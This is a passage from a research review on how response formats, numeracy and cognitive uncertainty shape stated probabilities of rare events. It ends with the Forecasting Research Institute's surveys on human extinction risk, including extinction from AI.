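One explanation for compression is that people lean toward a middling answer when they aren't sure they have worked out the right one. Enke and Graeber (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, using online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In their model, a person has an imprecise sense of the correct answer and a default somewhere in the middle, and gives the default more weight when that sense is less precise.

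In one task, participants learned how likely a computer was to choose each of two urns filled with coloured balls. They saw the colour of a ball from the chosen urn and stated the chance that the computer had chosen a particular urn. They then said how certain they were that their answer was within one percentage point of the correct one, which is given by Bayes's rule. Cognitive uncertainty is their remaining doubt, so a person who is 70% certain has a cognitive uncertainty of 30%. It was above zero for 93% of answers.

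When Enke and Graeber related the logit of people's answers to the logit of the correct answers, the slope was 0.55 for people with no cognitive uncertainty. It fell by 0.42 times the cognitive uncertainty, so it was 0.34 for those with 50% uncertainty. These slopes correspond to g if we assume that a person who thought the problem through perfectly would believe the correct answer. People who were less certain also gave forecasts closer to 50% about the stock market, inflation and the distribution of incomes.

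A slope of 0.55 is surprisingly low for people who reported no doubt at all. But the median answers of people with little doubt were fairly close to correct, so a good part of the low slope probably comes from a minority with large errors. That would be random error more than compression. Random error and compression also tend to occur together. When a problem came up twice, participants with more cognitive uncertainty gave answers that were further apart (a correlation of 0.30). Enke and Graeber put the default in the urn tasks very close to 50%, but leave open whether it is a fixed starting point or the average of people's random choices.

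With these slopes and an anchor of 50%, a person who believes the chance is one in 10,000 would state about 0.6% with no cognitive uncertainty and about 4% with cognitive uncertainty of 50%. Both figures are guesses, because the analysis counted every answer of 0% as 1% and provides little evidence about chances far below that.

Compression may also be weaker for extreme probabilities. Participants in the urn task were surer of their answers when the correct one was near 0% or 100%. The model in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* suggests a similar pattern, because it assumes that people discount an estimate more when their mental representation of a proportion is vaguer, and that this vagueness is greatest at 50% and shrinks toward both ends. But in an urn task, a correct answer near zero means that the evidence was clear. People can think a catastrophe is very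 unlikely even when the evidence is unclear, and we have no reason to expect them to be as sure of that estimate.

The best evidence that trouble with numbers causes compression comes from an experiment in which Enke and Graeber showed randomly chosen participants the percentages as arithmetic problems. A 10% chance of winning a lottery, for example, became a chance of (7 × 6 / 2 − 11)%. In the urn task, this raised cognitive uncertainty by 48% and moved answers closer to the middle, although the correct answers were the same. A less numerate person may be in a similar position with ordinary percentages, but this is an analogy, because the experiment made the numbers harder for everyone in the group and did not compare people by skill.

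Cognitive uncertainty differs from low numeracy. Enke and Graeber found it largely unrelated to having a college degree and to scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. An educated person who finds a question hard may therefore pull their estimates toward the middle as much as anyone else. Women reported more cognitive uncertainty than men, by 5 to 11 percentage points.

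Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, confirmed the link between cognitive uncertainty and compression among 104 participants at a Swiss university laboratory, and then varied the anchor by changing the number of urns. Participants stated the chance that a computer had chosen urn A. One version had a single other urn. The second version split that urn into two identical ones, which left the chance for urn A unchanged but lowered its equal share from 50% to 33%. The average answer was 50% with two urns and 46% with three, from which Zihlmann calculated that people put about 26% of the weight on equal division.

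The difference was larger when participants judged themselves. On average, they put their chance of ranking first in a group of four at 38% when the only alternative was not ranking first, and at 22% when they had to give a chance for each of the four ranks. The anchor therefore seems to depend on how the researcher divides the possibilities. Enke and Graeber, however, got mixed results when they raised the number of outcomes from two to ten.

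Zihlmann's linear formula averages probabilities instead of their logits, which makes a large difference near zero. If a default of 50% gets 26% of the weight, a person who believes the chance is one in 10,000 would state 13% under the linear formula and 0.11% under the logit formula. With that weight, the linear formula can't produce an answer below 13%, yet people often give one, and working backward from an answer of 5% yields an impossible belief of about −11%. Zihlmann warns that the linear formula may fail near 0% and 100%. The logit formula is more plausible for rare events, but it too rests mostly on experiments with ordinary probabilities.

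### Studies of numeracy and stated risk

To test whether less numerate people give higher numbers, researchers have to measure numeracy and risk estimates in the same people. Most who have done so asked about cancer. Fallowfield and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that women with poor numeracy are more likely to overestimate their chance of dying of breast cancer. Winman and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, cite a 1995 study by Black and others as showing that less numerate people estimate risks less accurately. Neither paper gives the size of the difference.

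The mammography study by Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues found that numeracy had a large effect on how accurately women applied a benefit to their own estimates of their risk of death. A woman could greatly overestimate her risk and still do the calculation correctly, so the result doesn't show whether low numeracy raises the stated risk.

*Too Worried to Judge* bears more directly on the question. Participants read about a medical test for breast cancer or hypertension and rated how likely the disease was. For breast cancer, the less numerate gave an average rating of 3.13 and the more numerate 2.18. If the two groups were about equal in size, this is a substantial gap of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. A misplaced decimal point can't explain it, because participants gave ratings, not percentages. Worry might explain at least part of it. The less numerate participants were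 also more worried about breast cancer when they saw the figures as icons, but not when they saw them as counts of people.

*Factors Influencing Cancer Risk Perception in High Risk Populations*, a systematic review, describes a larger experiment by Zikmund-Fisher with 631 women who had a raised risk of breast cancer. Here too, as expected, those with higher numeracy saw less risk, in this case of side effects from tamoxifen, a preventive drug that can cause endometrial cancer. The link is therefore probably not limited to breast cancer. Both findings fit all three routes, but they also fit the simpler explanation that less numerate people more often say "fifty" when they don't know.

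### Calibration and numeracy

Winman and colleagues took more care than most researchers to separate numeracy from other abilities. They contacted randomly chosen adults in Uppsala, Sweden, and 213 took part. Each participant judged whether 100 statements about geography were true, such as that France has a larger area than Costa Rica, and rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. A well-calibrated person is right on 70% of the statements they rate at 70%.

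Only the less numerate half of the sample was overconfident. After adjustment for age, gender, the share of statements each person got right, and scores on Raven's matrices, one standard deviation more numeracy was associated with 0.26 standard deviations less miscalibration and 0.21 less overconfidence. It was also associated with 0.345 less error from curvature, meaning that accuracy rose more evenly with stated confidence. The effects are modest, but they remain after adjustments that most of the cancer research lacks.

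These results fit poorly, however, with the idea that low numeracy causes compression toward 50%, because overconfident people on this scale give answers that are too far from 50%. Winman and colleagues explain the result with a logit formula like Zhang and Maloney's, but apply it to how people perceive the numbers on the scale. A less numerate person feels little difference between 50%, 60% and 70%, so must move further along the scale to express the same confidence. If this also happened below 50%, a less numerate person who thought an event had a 1% chance would state less than 1%, whereas compression would push the answer above 1%. The study did not allow answers below 50%, so whether the effect occurs there is untested.

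Random error could explain the overconfidence without any special perception of numbers. Stated confidence had a floor of 50%, so someone who was only guessing could err only upward, just as someone judging an event with a chance near zero can. Errors near the 100% ceiling lower answers instead, but participants were right 67% of the time on average, which is closer to the floor. If less numerate people make larger random errors, they would look overconfident here and would overstate the chance of rare events elsewhere. Random error could then explain both the Uppsala results and those of the cancer studies, though no one has tested this directly.

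### Training people in numeracy

A better test is to raise some people's numeracy and see whether their answers change. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, tried this with six online training sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. Some participants practised estimating sums or differences of numerals or groups of dots, while a control group practised remembering sequences of squares. The analysis covered 321 people.

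The training had a small effect on numeracy. Afterwards, people who had practised arithmetic averaged about 3.9 out of 7 on a test of probabilities and percentages, compared with 3.4 in the control group. They did no better on ordinary arithmetic. The researchers gave the probability test only at the end, so they couldn't check directly that the groups had started with similar scores, although the groups were similar in arithmetic and in confidence with numbers.

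The participants then stated the chances of related events, such as having something stolen in the next year, having it stolen in the next five years, or having a burglar break in and steal it. Answers were inconsistent if, for example, they made a theft less likely over five years than over one, or a theft with a break-in more likely than a theft of any kind. When Chesney and colleagues scored only whether answers were inconsistent, the average was 0.33 after numeracy training and 0.42 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07).

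A second measure, based on proportions, did reach that standard (p = 0.02). The paper describes this as an improvement, but its printed averages are 0.17 for the trained groups and 0.12 for the control group, which would mean that training made people less consistent. The figures may be a misprint, but until they are corrected, the second result adds little support to the first. The researchers also report that better numeracy scores accounted for the benefit of training. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because they measured numeracy and consistency in the same final session, and people who are good at one tend to be good at the other anyway.

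Consistent answers can still be far too high. Someone who puts the chance of a burglary at 30% this year and 80% over five years is being consistent, but both figures are far too high if their street hasn't had a burglary for decades. The experiment measured whether people's answers were consistent, not whether they were too high, so it can't show that numeracy training lowers the stated chance of rare events. About half of the eligible recruits also dropped out or were excluded, and those who finished six sessions of arithmetic practice are unlikely to be typical of people who dislike numbers.

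### Education, knowledge and general ability

Less numerate people differ from others in many ways, any of which could raise the probabilities they state. They have less schooling on average and may know less about the hazard. They may also have misread the statistics they came across, for example by taking one in 1,000 for a bigger risk than one in 100 because 1,000 is the larger number. In that case, they are accurately reporting a false belief that resulted from low numeracy. This is different from the three routes, and a better response format wouldn't correct the belief.

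A small study of a decision aid suggests that explanation helps correct such beliefs. *Why Breast Cancer Risk by the Numbers Is Not Enough* reports how 34 women in New York estimated their own risk of breast cancer before and after using a program that explained it. Their average estimate for the next five years fell from 10.4% to 5.3%. Among the women with low numeracy, the share with accurate estimates rose from 46% to 70%, the same as the final share for the whole group. Their numeracy can't have changed much in one session, which suggests that lack of knowledge was part of the problem. However, the study had no control group, and a program that shows people small numbers may also teach them to give small numbers.

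Before using the program, the women on average put their risk at 10.4% over five years and only 13.1% over their whole lives. This resembles the answers of the teenagers who gave nearly the same chance of dying within one year as within several. People who carefully converted a belief into a percentage, even if they made small mistakes, should have given a much higher figure for a lifetime than for five years.

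General ability is harder to rule out, because numeracy and reasoning overlap so much. In Uppsala, numeracy still predicted calibration among people with the same score on Raven's matrices. Klaczynski (2014), in *Heuristics and biases*, found a more complicated relationship among 216 American undergraduates. They solved problems in which intuition conflicted with the numbers, such as whether nine winning tickets in 100 are better odds than one in ten. More numerate students answered more accurately only if they also scored fairly high on general ability and on a questionnaire about reflective thinking. Skill with percentages may not help people much if they don't stop to apply it, so a numeracy score can overstate how well someone will handle a quick survey question.

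Some researchers have found no difference between more and less numerate people. Fallowfield and colleagues cite a study that showed patients the risk score from a genomic test in six formats, and patients made many errors whatever their numeracy. Compression also can't explain one result in the youth survey. On average, girls put their chance of becoming pregnant within a year at less than half the true rate, which made their answers further from 50% than the true rate was. Random error near zero would not have lowered their answers either. The girls presumably believed that pregnancy was unlikely to happen to them, and such a mistaken belief can easily outweigh any increase from poor numeracy.

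## How the response scale changes the number

A person who has a definite belief and handles percentages well can still give a misleading answer if the scale doesn't include the right one. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. The table shows the closest answers they can give on several kinds of scale.

| Scale | Her closest answer | Compared with her belief |
|---|---|---|
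| Open-ended question, whole percentages | 0% or 1% | Zero, or 100 times |
| Open-ended question, decimals allowed | 0.01% | Exact |
| Linear scale 1,000 pixels long | 0% or 0.1% | Zero, or 10 times |
| Magnifier scale, logarithmic below 1% | About 0.01% | Roughly exact |
| Options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten | 0% or 10% | Zero, or 1,000 times |
| Answer bins, the lowest from 0% to 10% | The lowest bin | 500 times, if the researcher records the midpoint |
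| Verbal categories | "Almost zero" | No number to compare |

If 1,000 people share her belief and answer in whole percentages, their mean will be right only if exactly 10 of them round up to 1% and the rest round down to 0%. If 100 round up, the mean is 0.1%, ten times what they all believe. Allowing decimals helps less than the table suggests, because people rarely use them. In Bruine de Bruin and Carman's 2018 experiment, about 1,800 people typed their percentages, and hardly any of their answers contained a decimal.

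With bins, the researcher can overstate her belief even if she answers truthfully. If all 1,000 people tick the lowest bin and the researcher counts each answer as the bin's midpoint, the reported mean is 5%. A researcher who reports only the share of people in each bin avoids this, but can't distinguish an estimate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 9%. Some surveys about AI also use bins, including one at Harvard. The one-in-X format would let her write 10,000 directly, but it has other problems.

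### Typing a percentage or clicking on a line

Bruine de Bruin and Carman ran their experiment with 5,366 members of a Dutch internet panel, which recruits households at random from the population register. They randomly assigned each person to type a percentage, to click on a linear scale from 0% to 100%, or to click on such a scale and then refine the answer in a magnified box. The 18 questions covered the next day's weather, flu, heart disease and the respondent's death within 10 or 20 years.

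Focal responses (0%, 50% or 100%) made up 31% of typed answers but only 5% of answers on each of the two visual scales. Part of this drop occurs because the visual scales recorded clicks to two decimals, so a person who aimed for the middle might register 49.93%, which doesn't count as 50%. With every answer rounded to a whole percentage, focal responses made up 32% of typed answers, 15% of answers on the linear scale and 20% on the magnifier scale. Someone who aims for 50% and hits 48% still isn't counted, so the real reduction is probably somewhat smaller.

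After rounding, fifties fell from 13% of typed answers to 9% of answers on the linear scale, while zeros fell from 13% to 5%. The larger drop in zeros matters for rare events, because many people who would type 0% evidently click a little to the right of the zero end on a line.

The difference in focal responses between more and less numerate people almost disappeared on the linear scale. Among people who typed their answers, those with below-median numeracy gave focal responses 9 percentage points more often than the others. On the linear scale, the gap was zero in the raw answers and about two points after rounding. Less numerate people using that scale still gave 50% as their answer more often than the more numerate did (10% of rounded answers compared with 7%).

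The linear scale made the less numerate people's uncertainty harder to see in the numbers, but we shouldn't conclude that they had become better informed. Half of the sample had to explain some of their answers, and across the three scales the less numerate chose "no one can know the chances" for 64% of these answers, against 51% for the more numerate. The linear scale is therefore less useful for counting people who have no estimate to give.

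The averages give little evidence that a visual scale lowers exaggerated estimates. Bruine de Bruin and Carman found no systematic difference between the three scales, and every average on a visual scale was less than five points from the typed one. The table gives the means for five of the questions.

| Event | Typed | Linear | Magnifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die in the next 10 years | 24.0% | 24.6% | 23.8% |
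| Die in the next 20 years | 37.4% | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| Get heart disease in the next 5 years | 14.5% | 17.6% | 17.3% |
| Get the flu and recover within 2 weeks, after a flu shot | 68.8% | 64.1% | 64.8% |
| Get the flu and die, without a flu shot | 11.8% | 14.0% | 13.8% |

The visual scales may, however, have compressed answers toward the middle. The means for all eight questions about heart disease and death from flu were higher on both visual scales than in the typed answers, while the means for the four questions with typed means above 50% were all lower. One possible reason is that people who would have typed 0% or 100% clicked near the end of the line instead of exactly on it.

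Death from flu in a single winter is the only one of these events that is rare for most adults, so a better scale should have helped most there. Of the typed answers to the question about dying from flu without a flu shot, 48% were focal responses. At least half of those must have been zeros, because otherwise the mean would have been above 12%. Both visual scales reduced focal responses to this question, but the mean rose by about two percentage points and remained implausibly high.

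Answers on the visual scales were at least as informative about differences between people as typed answers. The stated chance of dying within ten years correlated with age at 0.43 when people typed it, 0.49 on the linear scale and 0.47 on the magnifier scale. People who thought they would probably catch flu without a shot were also more likely to report four months later that they had had the shot, and this link was strongest on the linear scale. Respondents also liked the survey with the linear scale slightly better, which is why the researchers recommend it. That is good advice for ordinary health risks, but a linear scale is little use to someone who thinks a risk is 1 in 10,000.

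### The dispute over the magnifier

In 2000, two of the mammography study's researchers, with Fischhoff and others, proposed a scale with a magnifying glass over the range from 0% to 1%. Inside the glass the scale is logarithmic, so one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 are equally spaced. About 200 people tried it and several other scales. Their median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about one in 100 on a linear scale and one in 100,000 on the magnifier scale. The linear-scale estimate would make sextuplets nearly as common as twins. The magnifier made no difference for common events, such as catching a cold in the next year.

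This apparent success may arise because respondents take the magnifying glass over the smallest numbers as a hint that the researcher expects a small number, which would lower their answers for any event. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, tested this with 463 undergraduates. Without any figures to go on, students who used the magnifier scale gave lower answers than those who used a standard scale, both for events with chances above 1% and for those below. A second study with 105 undergraduates also found lower answers for common events. In a third, 222 patients with high blood pressure at a veterans' hospital judged their own risk of a heart attack and a stroke, and those who used the magnifier scale again gave lower answers.

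The two sets of results disagree about common events. The people in the original test filled in all the scales, so they may have remembered rating a cold as likely and repeated that answer. Gurmankin and colleagues randomly assigned the undergraduates to one scale or the other, which better tests whether the scale itself changes the answer. They conclude that researchers should not use the magnifier for high-probability events.

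Their results do not show that the lower answers were worse. If the patients overestimated their risk of a stroke on the standard scale, a lower number could have been closer to the truth. But when nobody knows an event's probability, we can't tell in advance whether the magnifier is needed. A survey about human extinction would include some people who think the chance is one in a million and others who think it is 20%, and a scale that helps the first group might lead the second to say 10%.

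When Gurmankin and colleagues gave students numerical information about the risks, the scale no longer affected their answers. This suggests that people who already have a figure in mind can report it on either scale, while those without one take guidance from the scale. If the same holds for AI, the choice of scale should matter more for respondents who have never worked out an estimate than for forecasters who have.

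An online survey can show the magnified low end of the scale only to people who give very low answers. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, asked people to estimate their chance of catching H1N1 swine flu and their chance of dying if they caught it. Everyone first answered on an ordinary linear scale. Only those who answered between 0% and 1% then saw a second question with more options in that range. After the second question, fewer people said 0%, and the revised answers predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour better than the first answers did.

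This is good evidence that people who answer 0% often believe the chance is small but above zero. If they had picked the finer values at random, the new numbers should not have predicted anything better than the original answers did. The two-step procedure also leaves high answers unchanged, which addresses the main objection to the magnifier. However, a person who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 but clicks on 3% never sees the finer options. Most of the teenagers who gave themselves a 10% or 50% chance of dying would therefore have been unable to correct their answers.

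The Dutch experiment can't settle this dispute, even though one of its scales also had a magnifier. The magnifier opened wherever people clicked and covered half a percentage point on either side, so it gave no cue that small numbers were likely. The scale also recorded only two decimal places, so the smallest answer above zero was 0.01%, and people who believed the chance was one in a million had to overstate it a hundredfold or answer 0%.

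### Answer options and the risk of violence

The clearest demonstration that people take guidance from a scale comes from psychiatry, where courts sometimes ask how likely a patient is to harm someone. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) gave 191 people, mostly students, 32 short descriptions of imaginary patients. One was a 25-year-old bus driver with no delusions, no history of assault and many friends. Participants circled the chance that the patient would harm someone within three years. They also said whether they would call the patient dangerous, and whether they favoured forced treatment if the patient refused to enter hospital.

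Half of them chose from 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The other half had 13 options, which included "less than 1 chance in 1,000", 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and ended with "greater than 40%". Slovic and Monahan then repeated the experiment, using eight of the descriptions, with 137 forensic clinicians who had a median of 12 years in practice.

| Result | Steps of ten | More small options |
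|---|---|---|
| Mean probability, mostly students | 44% | 12% |
| Mean probability, clinicians | 41% | 19% |
| Cases judged dangerous, mostly students | 37% | 30.5% |
| Cases judged dangerous, clinicians | 33% | 33% |

The two groups of clinicians judged patients dangerous equally often, yet one group's average probability was more than twice the other's. The groups also ranked the patients almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99 between the average probabilities on the two scales. Patient 4, for instance, ranked in the middle on both scales, at 52% on one and 27% on the other. A judge might well decide differently if told 52% rather than 27%.

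Slovic and Monahan conclude that people treated the options as if they were rating points numbered 1 to 11 or 1 to 13, and paid little attention to the printed percentages. The threshold at which people began to call patients dangerous supports this. Among the mostly student participants who had a clear threshold, the median was 60% on the first scale and 20% on the second, and both options are about 60% of the way up their lists. The middle option was 50% on the first scale and 15% on the second, so a person who wanted to say "medium risk" would give very different probabilities depending on the scale.

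But the second scale also differed at the top. It offered no distinctions above 40%, so anyone who wanted to separate a fairly violent patient from a very violent one had to give the first a lower number. (The researchers counted "greater than 40%" as 70% when calculating averages.) We therefore can't attribute the whole drop to the added small options. A survey that added them and kept all the large ones might show a weaker effect.

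A more charitable reading is that participants assumed the researchers knew how often patients become violent and had chosen the options to match, so they took a list full of small numbers as evidence about the risk. In that case the scale would have changed what they believed. The mostly student group did judge slightly fewer patients dangerous with the second scale, which fits this reading. The clinicians did not, and it is hard to see how their beliefs about violence could have halved without affecting whom they called dangerous. For them, at least, the scale seems to have changed mainly the number they gave.

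Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent summaries of actual patients to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. Those whose scale made finer distinctions among small probabilities again judged the patients less likely to harm someone. Teaching respondents how to make such judgments did not remove the effect, and neither did asking how many similar patients would harm someone instead of asking for a probability.

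The clinicians gave lower numbers when asked for frequencies instead of percentages, but at any given number they considered the patient a higher risk. Slovic and colleagues attribute the higher perceived risk to the frightening images that frequencies evoke. "Ten of 100 such patients" may bring ten violent people to mind, while "10%" does not. A researcher who switched from percentages to frequencies could record lower probabilities from people who were just as worried.

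These clinicians were judging a kind of event they knew from their work, with a probability of perhaps a few percent or a few tens of percent. Nobody in the experiments judged an unprecedented catastrophe. But if trained professionals can halve their stated probabilities when the response options change, people asked about AI catastrophe probably wouldn't do much better, since they have far less experience with the subject.

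### How the researcher divides the events

The violence experiments changed the list of possible answers, but changing the list of events can also change the probabilities people state. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that these probabilities lean toward equal shares for all the events listed. They suggest that people start by giving each event the same probability, which they call an "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know.

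Suppose an analyst asks how many people the next pandemic will kill, and a respondent divides the probability equally among the options. If the options are "under a million" and "a million or more", the respondent gives a million or more deaths a 50% chance. If the analyst splits the upper range into four options and leaves the lower one whole, the respondent gives those four a combined chance of 80%, even though the analyst has provided no evidence about pandemics.

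Wording alone may change how people divide up the possibilities. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman describe experiments from 2003 by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. People tend to think of two outcomes, yes and no, when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, but seven when asked whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday. In questions of this sort, where people had little or no information, the first wording led to more answers of one half, and the second to more answers of one divided by the number of possibilities.

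The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. People who read part of a job applicant's letter of recommendation gave a median chance of success of 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a comparison with the other candidates. But the original groups were small, with 32 and 41 people in this study. When Ding and Feldman repeated four of the experiments with 603 Americans, most of the effects reappeared in weaker form. Results were inconsistent for one of the questions about events people knew little about and for an experiment in which people chose whether to take a bet. The effect is probably real, but smaller and less dependable than the early results suggested.

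Even a slight tendency toward equal shares can matter for a rare event. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models an answer as a weighted sum of the evidence for an event and an equal share. If the equal share gets a weight of 10%, the woman who believes 1 in 10,000 will say 5% when the list contains two events and 1% when it contains ten. We shouldn't take those figures literally, because Zihlmann's similar formula already gave implausible results near zero. But they illustrate how a long list can lower the stated probability of one disaster by giving each item a smaller share.

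Researchers could ask about the same event with several lists of answer options and report how much the answers change. If the stated chance of an AI catastrophe varied between 2% and 10% from list to list, we would know not to read much into a difference between 3% and 6% in an ordinary survey.

### Words instead of numbers

Verbal categories let people answer without choosing a number. *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination*, a study of adults in Hong Kong, used a seven-point scale that ran from "almost zero" through "moderate" to "almost certain", alongside a percentage scale. The woman who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 can tick "almost zero", but so can someone who believes it is 1 in a billion, and perhaps someone who believes it is 1 in 200. These three people would take very different precautions if they acted on their beliefs.

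Intelligence analysts in the United States have used a scale that combines words and numbers. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes its seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly", each with its own range of probabilities. The scale includes these ranges because readers interpret the words alone so differently. When people put numbers on the word "possible", the middle half of their answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds.

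The meaning of a phrase also depends on the event. Mellers and colleagues report that "a good chance" of being assaulted sounded higher to most people than "a good chance" of rain tomorrow. The event's severity matters too. If people use words differently for terrible events, we can't compare their answers about human extinction and a flood, even when they tick the same box.

Verbal answers can still be useful. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite studies in which verbal answers predicted behaviour and outcomes, and note that they may suit people who are not thinking in numbers. Such answers may be enough for a researcher who wants to know who will get vaccinated. But a researcher can't check "very small" against a death rate, so a verbal scale can't show whether people overestimate a risk or by how much.

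### Lower answers and more accurate answers

A lower stated probability for a rare event doesn't by itself show that a new scale is more accurate, because dividing every answer by ten would also lower it. Suppose three events have true chances of 0.01%, 1% and 30%, and people using a standard scale say 2%, 5% and 35%. Dividing their answers by ten gives 0.2%, 0.5% and 3.5%, which brings the first two closer to the true chances but moves the third much further away.

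| True chance | Standard scale | Error | Divided by ten | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 200 times too high | 0.2% | 20 times too high |
| 1% | 5% | 5 times too high | 0.5% | 2 times too low |
| 30% | 35% | 1.2 times too high | 3.5% | 9 times too low |

Two of the three answers improve, and the typical error (the geometric mean of the three factors) falls from about 11 to 7, but nobody is any better at telling a rare event from a common one. If the test had included only the two rarer events, dividing by ten would have seemed to improve accuracy even more.

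A fair test would therefore include common events and treat underestimates as errors too. Researchers could randomly assign people to different scales, ask about events with known rates from one in a million to well above half, and plot the stated probabilities against the true ones on logarithmic axes. A scale that merely lowers the answers would shift the whole line down, while one that helps people distinguish large risks from small ones would make the line steeper, with answers coming closer to rising tenfold when the true rate does. The original magnifier results, with far lower answers for sextuplets and unchanged answers for colds, look like a steeper line. The lower answers for common events that Gurmankin and colleagues found look more like a downward shift.

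Correlations can't replace this test, because dividing every answer by ten leaves a correlation unchanged. The links with age in the Dutch experiment therefore show that people's answers were in a sensible order, but not that they were at the right level. In the violence experiments, Slovic and Monahan found nearly perfect correlations between scales whose averages differed by a factor of two or more.

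Researchers can also score forecasts against what happens. In the Good Judgment Project, which Mellers and colleagues describe, thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 geopolitical events. The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, so that zero is perfect. When they rounded the superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10%, the scores got significantly worse. An answer scale with only 11 options would therefore have lost some of the information in those forecasts.

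This method works poorly for very small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0002 and a forecast of 0.01% gets almost zero. A forecast of 40% gets 0.32, so an ordinary mistake on one question changes the total score more than choosing 1% instead of 0.01% on over a thousand others. Researchers would also need about 10,000 separate questions about one-in-10,000 events to expect even one of them to occur.

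Neither method works for human extinction, but researchers can still check whether answers about it are consistent. For example, extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. If people break such rules more often on one scale than on another, that is a reason to avoid the first scale. But a scale could pass this test and still produce numbers that are far too low, because dividing every answer by ten would break none of these rules.

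## Human extinction asked as a percentage and as one in X

In the violence experiments, changing the answer options changed the average probability by a factor of two to four. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed a question about human extinction, the median answer changed by a factor of several hundred thousand. The respondents were members of the public whom the institute surveyed as a comparison group for the forecasters in the XPT.

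### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 169 forecasters went through four stages. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change. Participants first made their forecasts in private, then joined online teams, where they explained and debated their numbers. Teammates voted on the most useful comments, and the institute paid cash prizes to the winners. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. They also caution that there are limits to how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

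The experts volunteered for a long and unusual task, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out from the full results that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' medians therefore come from people who were willing to spend months on the subject, and other specialists might give different numbers.

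It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts of extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares the problem to asking someone for the chance that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter, when the firm will pay for the forecast after the quarter ends. The forecaster's best answer is zero, because the firm can pay only if it survives. For the questions about 2100, the institute therefore asked forecasters for an unpaid estimate. It also asked them to predict what superforecasters and other experts would say, and it could check and reward those predictions. The medians people usually quote come from the unpaid estimates.

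### The same people, asked twice

For the public survey, the institute recruited 912 college graduates on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave answers much like those of the tournament's forecasters. Karger said in the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking the experts, when it could have asked random people on the internet.

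The institute then went back to the same sample with a different question. It first showed respondents ten reference events with known probabilities. For example, a tossed coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president of the United States. Respondents then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

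| Group and question | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, one in X with reference events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

When the question asked for one in X instead of a percentage, the graduates' median was 750,000 times lower for extinction from any cause and 600,000 times lower for extinction from AI. By comparison, the experts' median for AI is eight times the superforecasters'. The graduates' medians for AI equate to 160 million expected deaths when given as a percentage and about 270 when given as one in X.

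Ordinary margins of error don't show that a change this large is possible. A reader of the announcement noted that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median chance of extinction was only twice the lower end. That interval measures only how much the median might have varied if other superforecasters had answered the same question, so it doesn't include the effect of changing the question.

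The graduates were more consistent about how the two risks compare. Their median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes when they gave percentages, and 50% when they filled in X. They seem to have had some view of AI's share of the risk, even though their estimates of the risk itself differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between the two formats.

### What changed between the questions

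The institute changed the format and added the reference events at the same time, so we can't tell which of them lowered the answers. Separating their effects would take four groups. Two would answer in percentages, one after seeing the rare reference events and one without them. The other two would fill in X, one after seeing those events, as the graduates did, and one without them.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about what the two missing groups would say. One expected the one-in-X format to produce very low estimates even with few examples, because people are used to hearing odds for lotteries and percentages for elections. This reader added that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low while a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, though the two are equal. That remark seems to count against the prediction, at least in part. If 1 in 1,000 feels high, people who want to express a low risk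 will have to pick a much larger X, but people who want to express a serious risk can stop at 1 in 1,000.

Another reader expected the rare examples to matter more than the format, and a third suggested a way to test this. Some respondents would see the original examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003% and the presidency at 0.00001%. Others would fill in X after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). This is a good design and would be cheap to run on Prolific.

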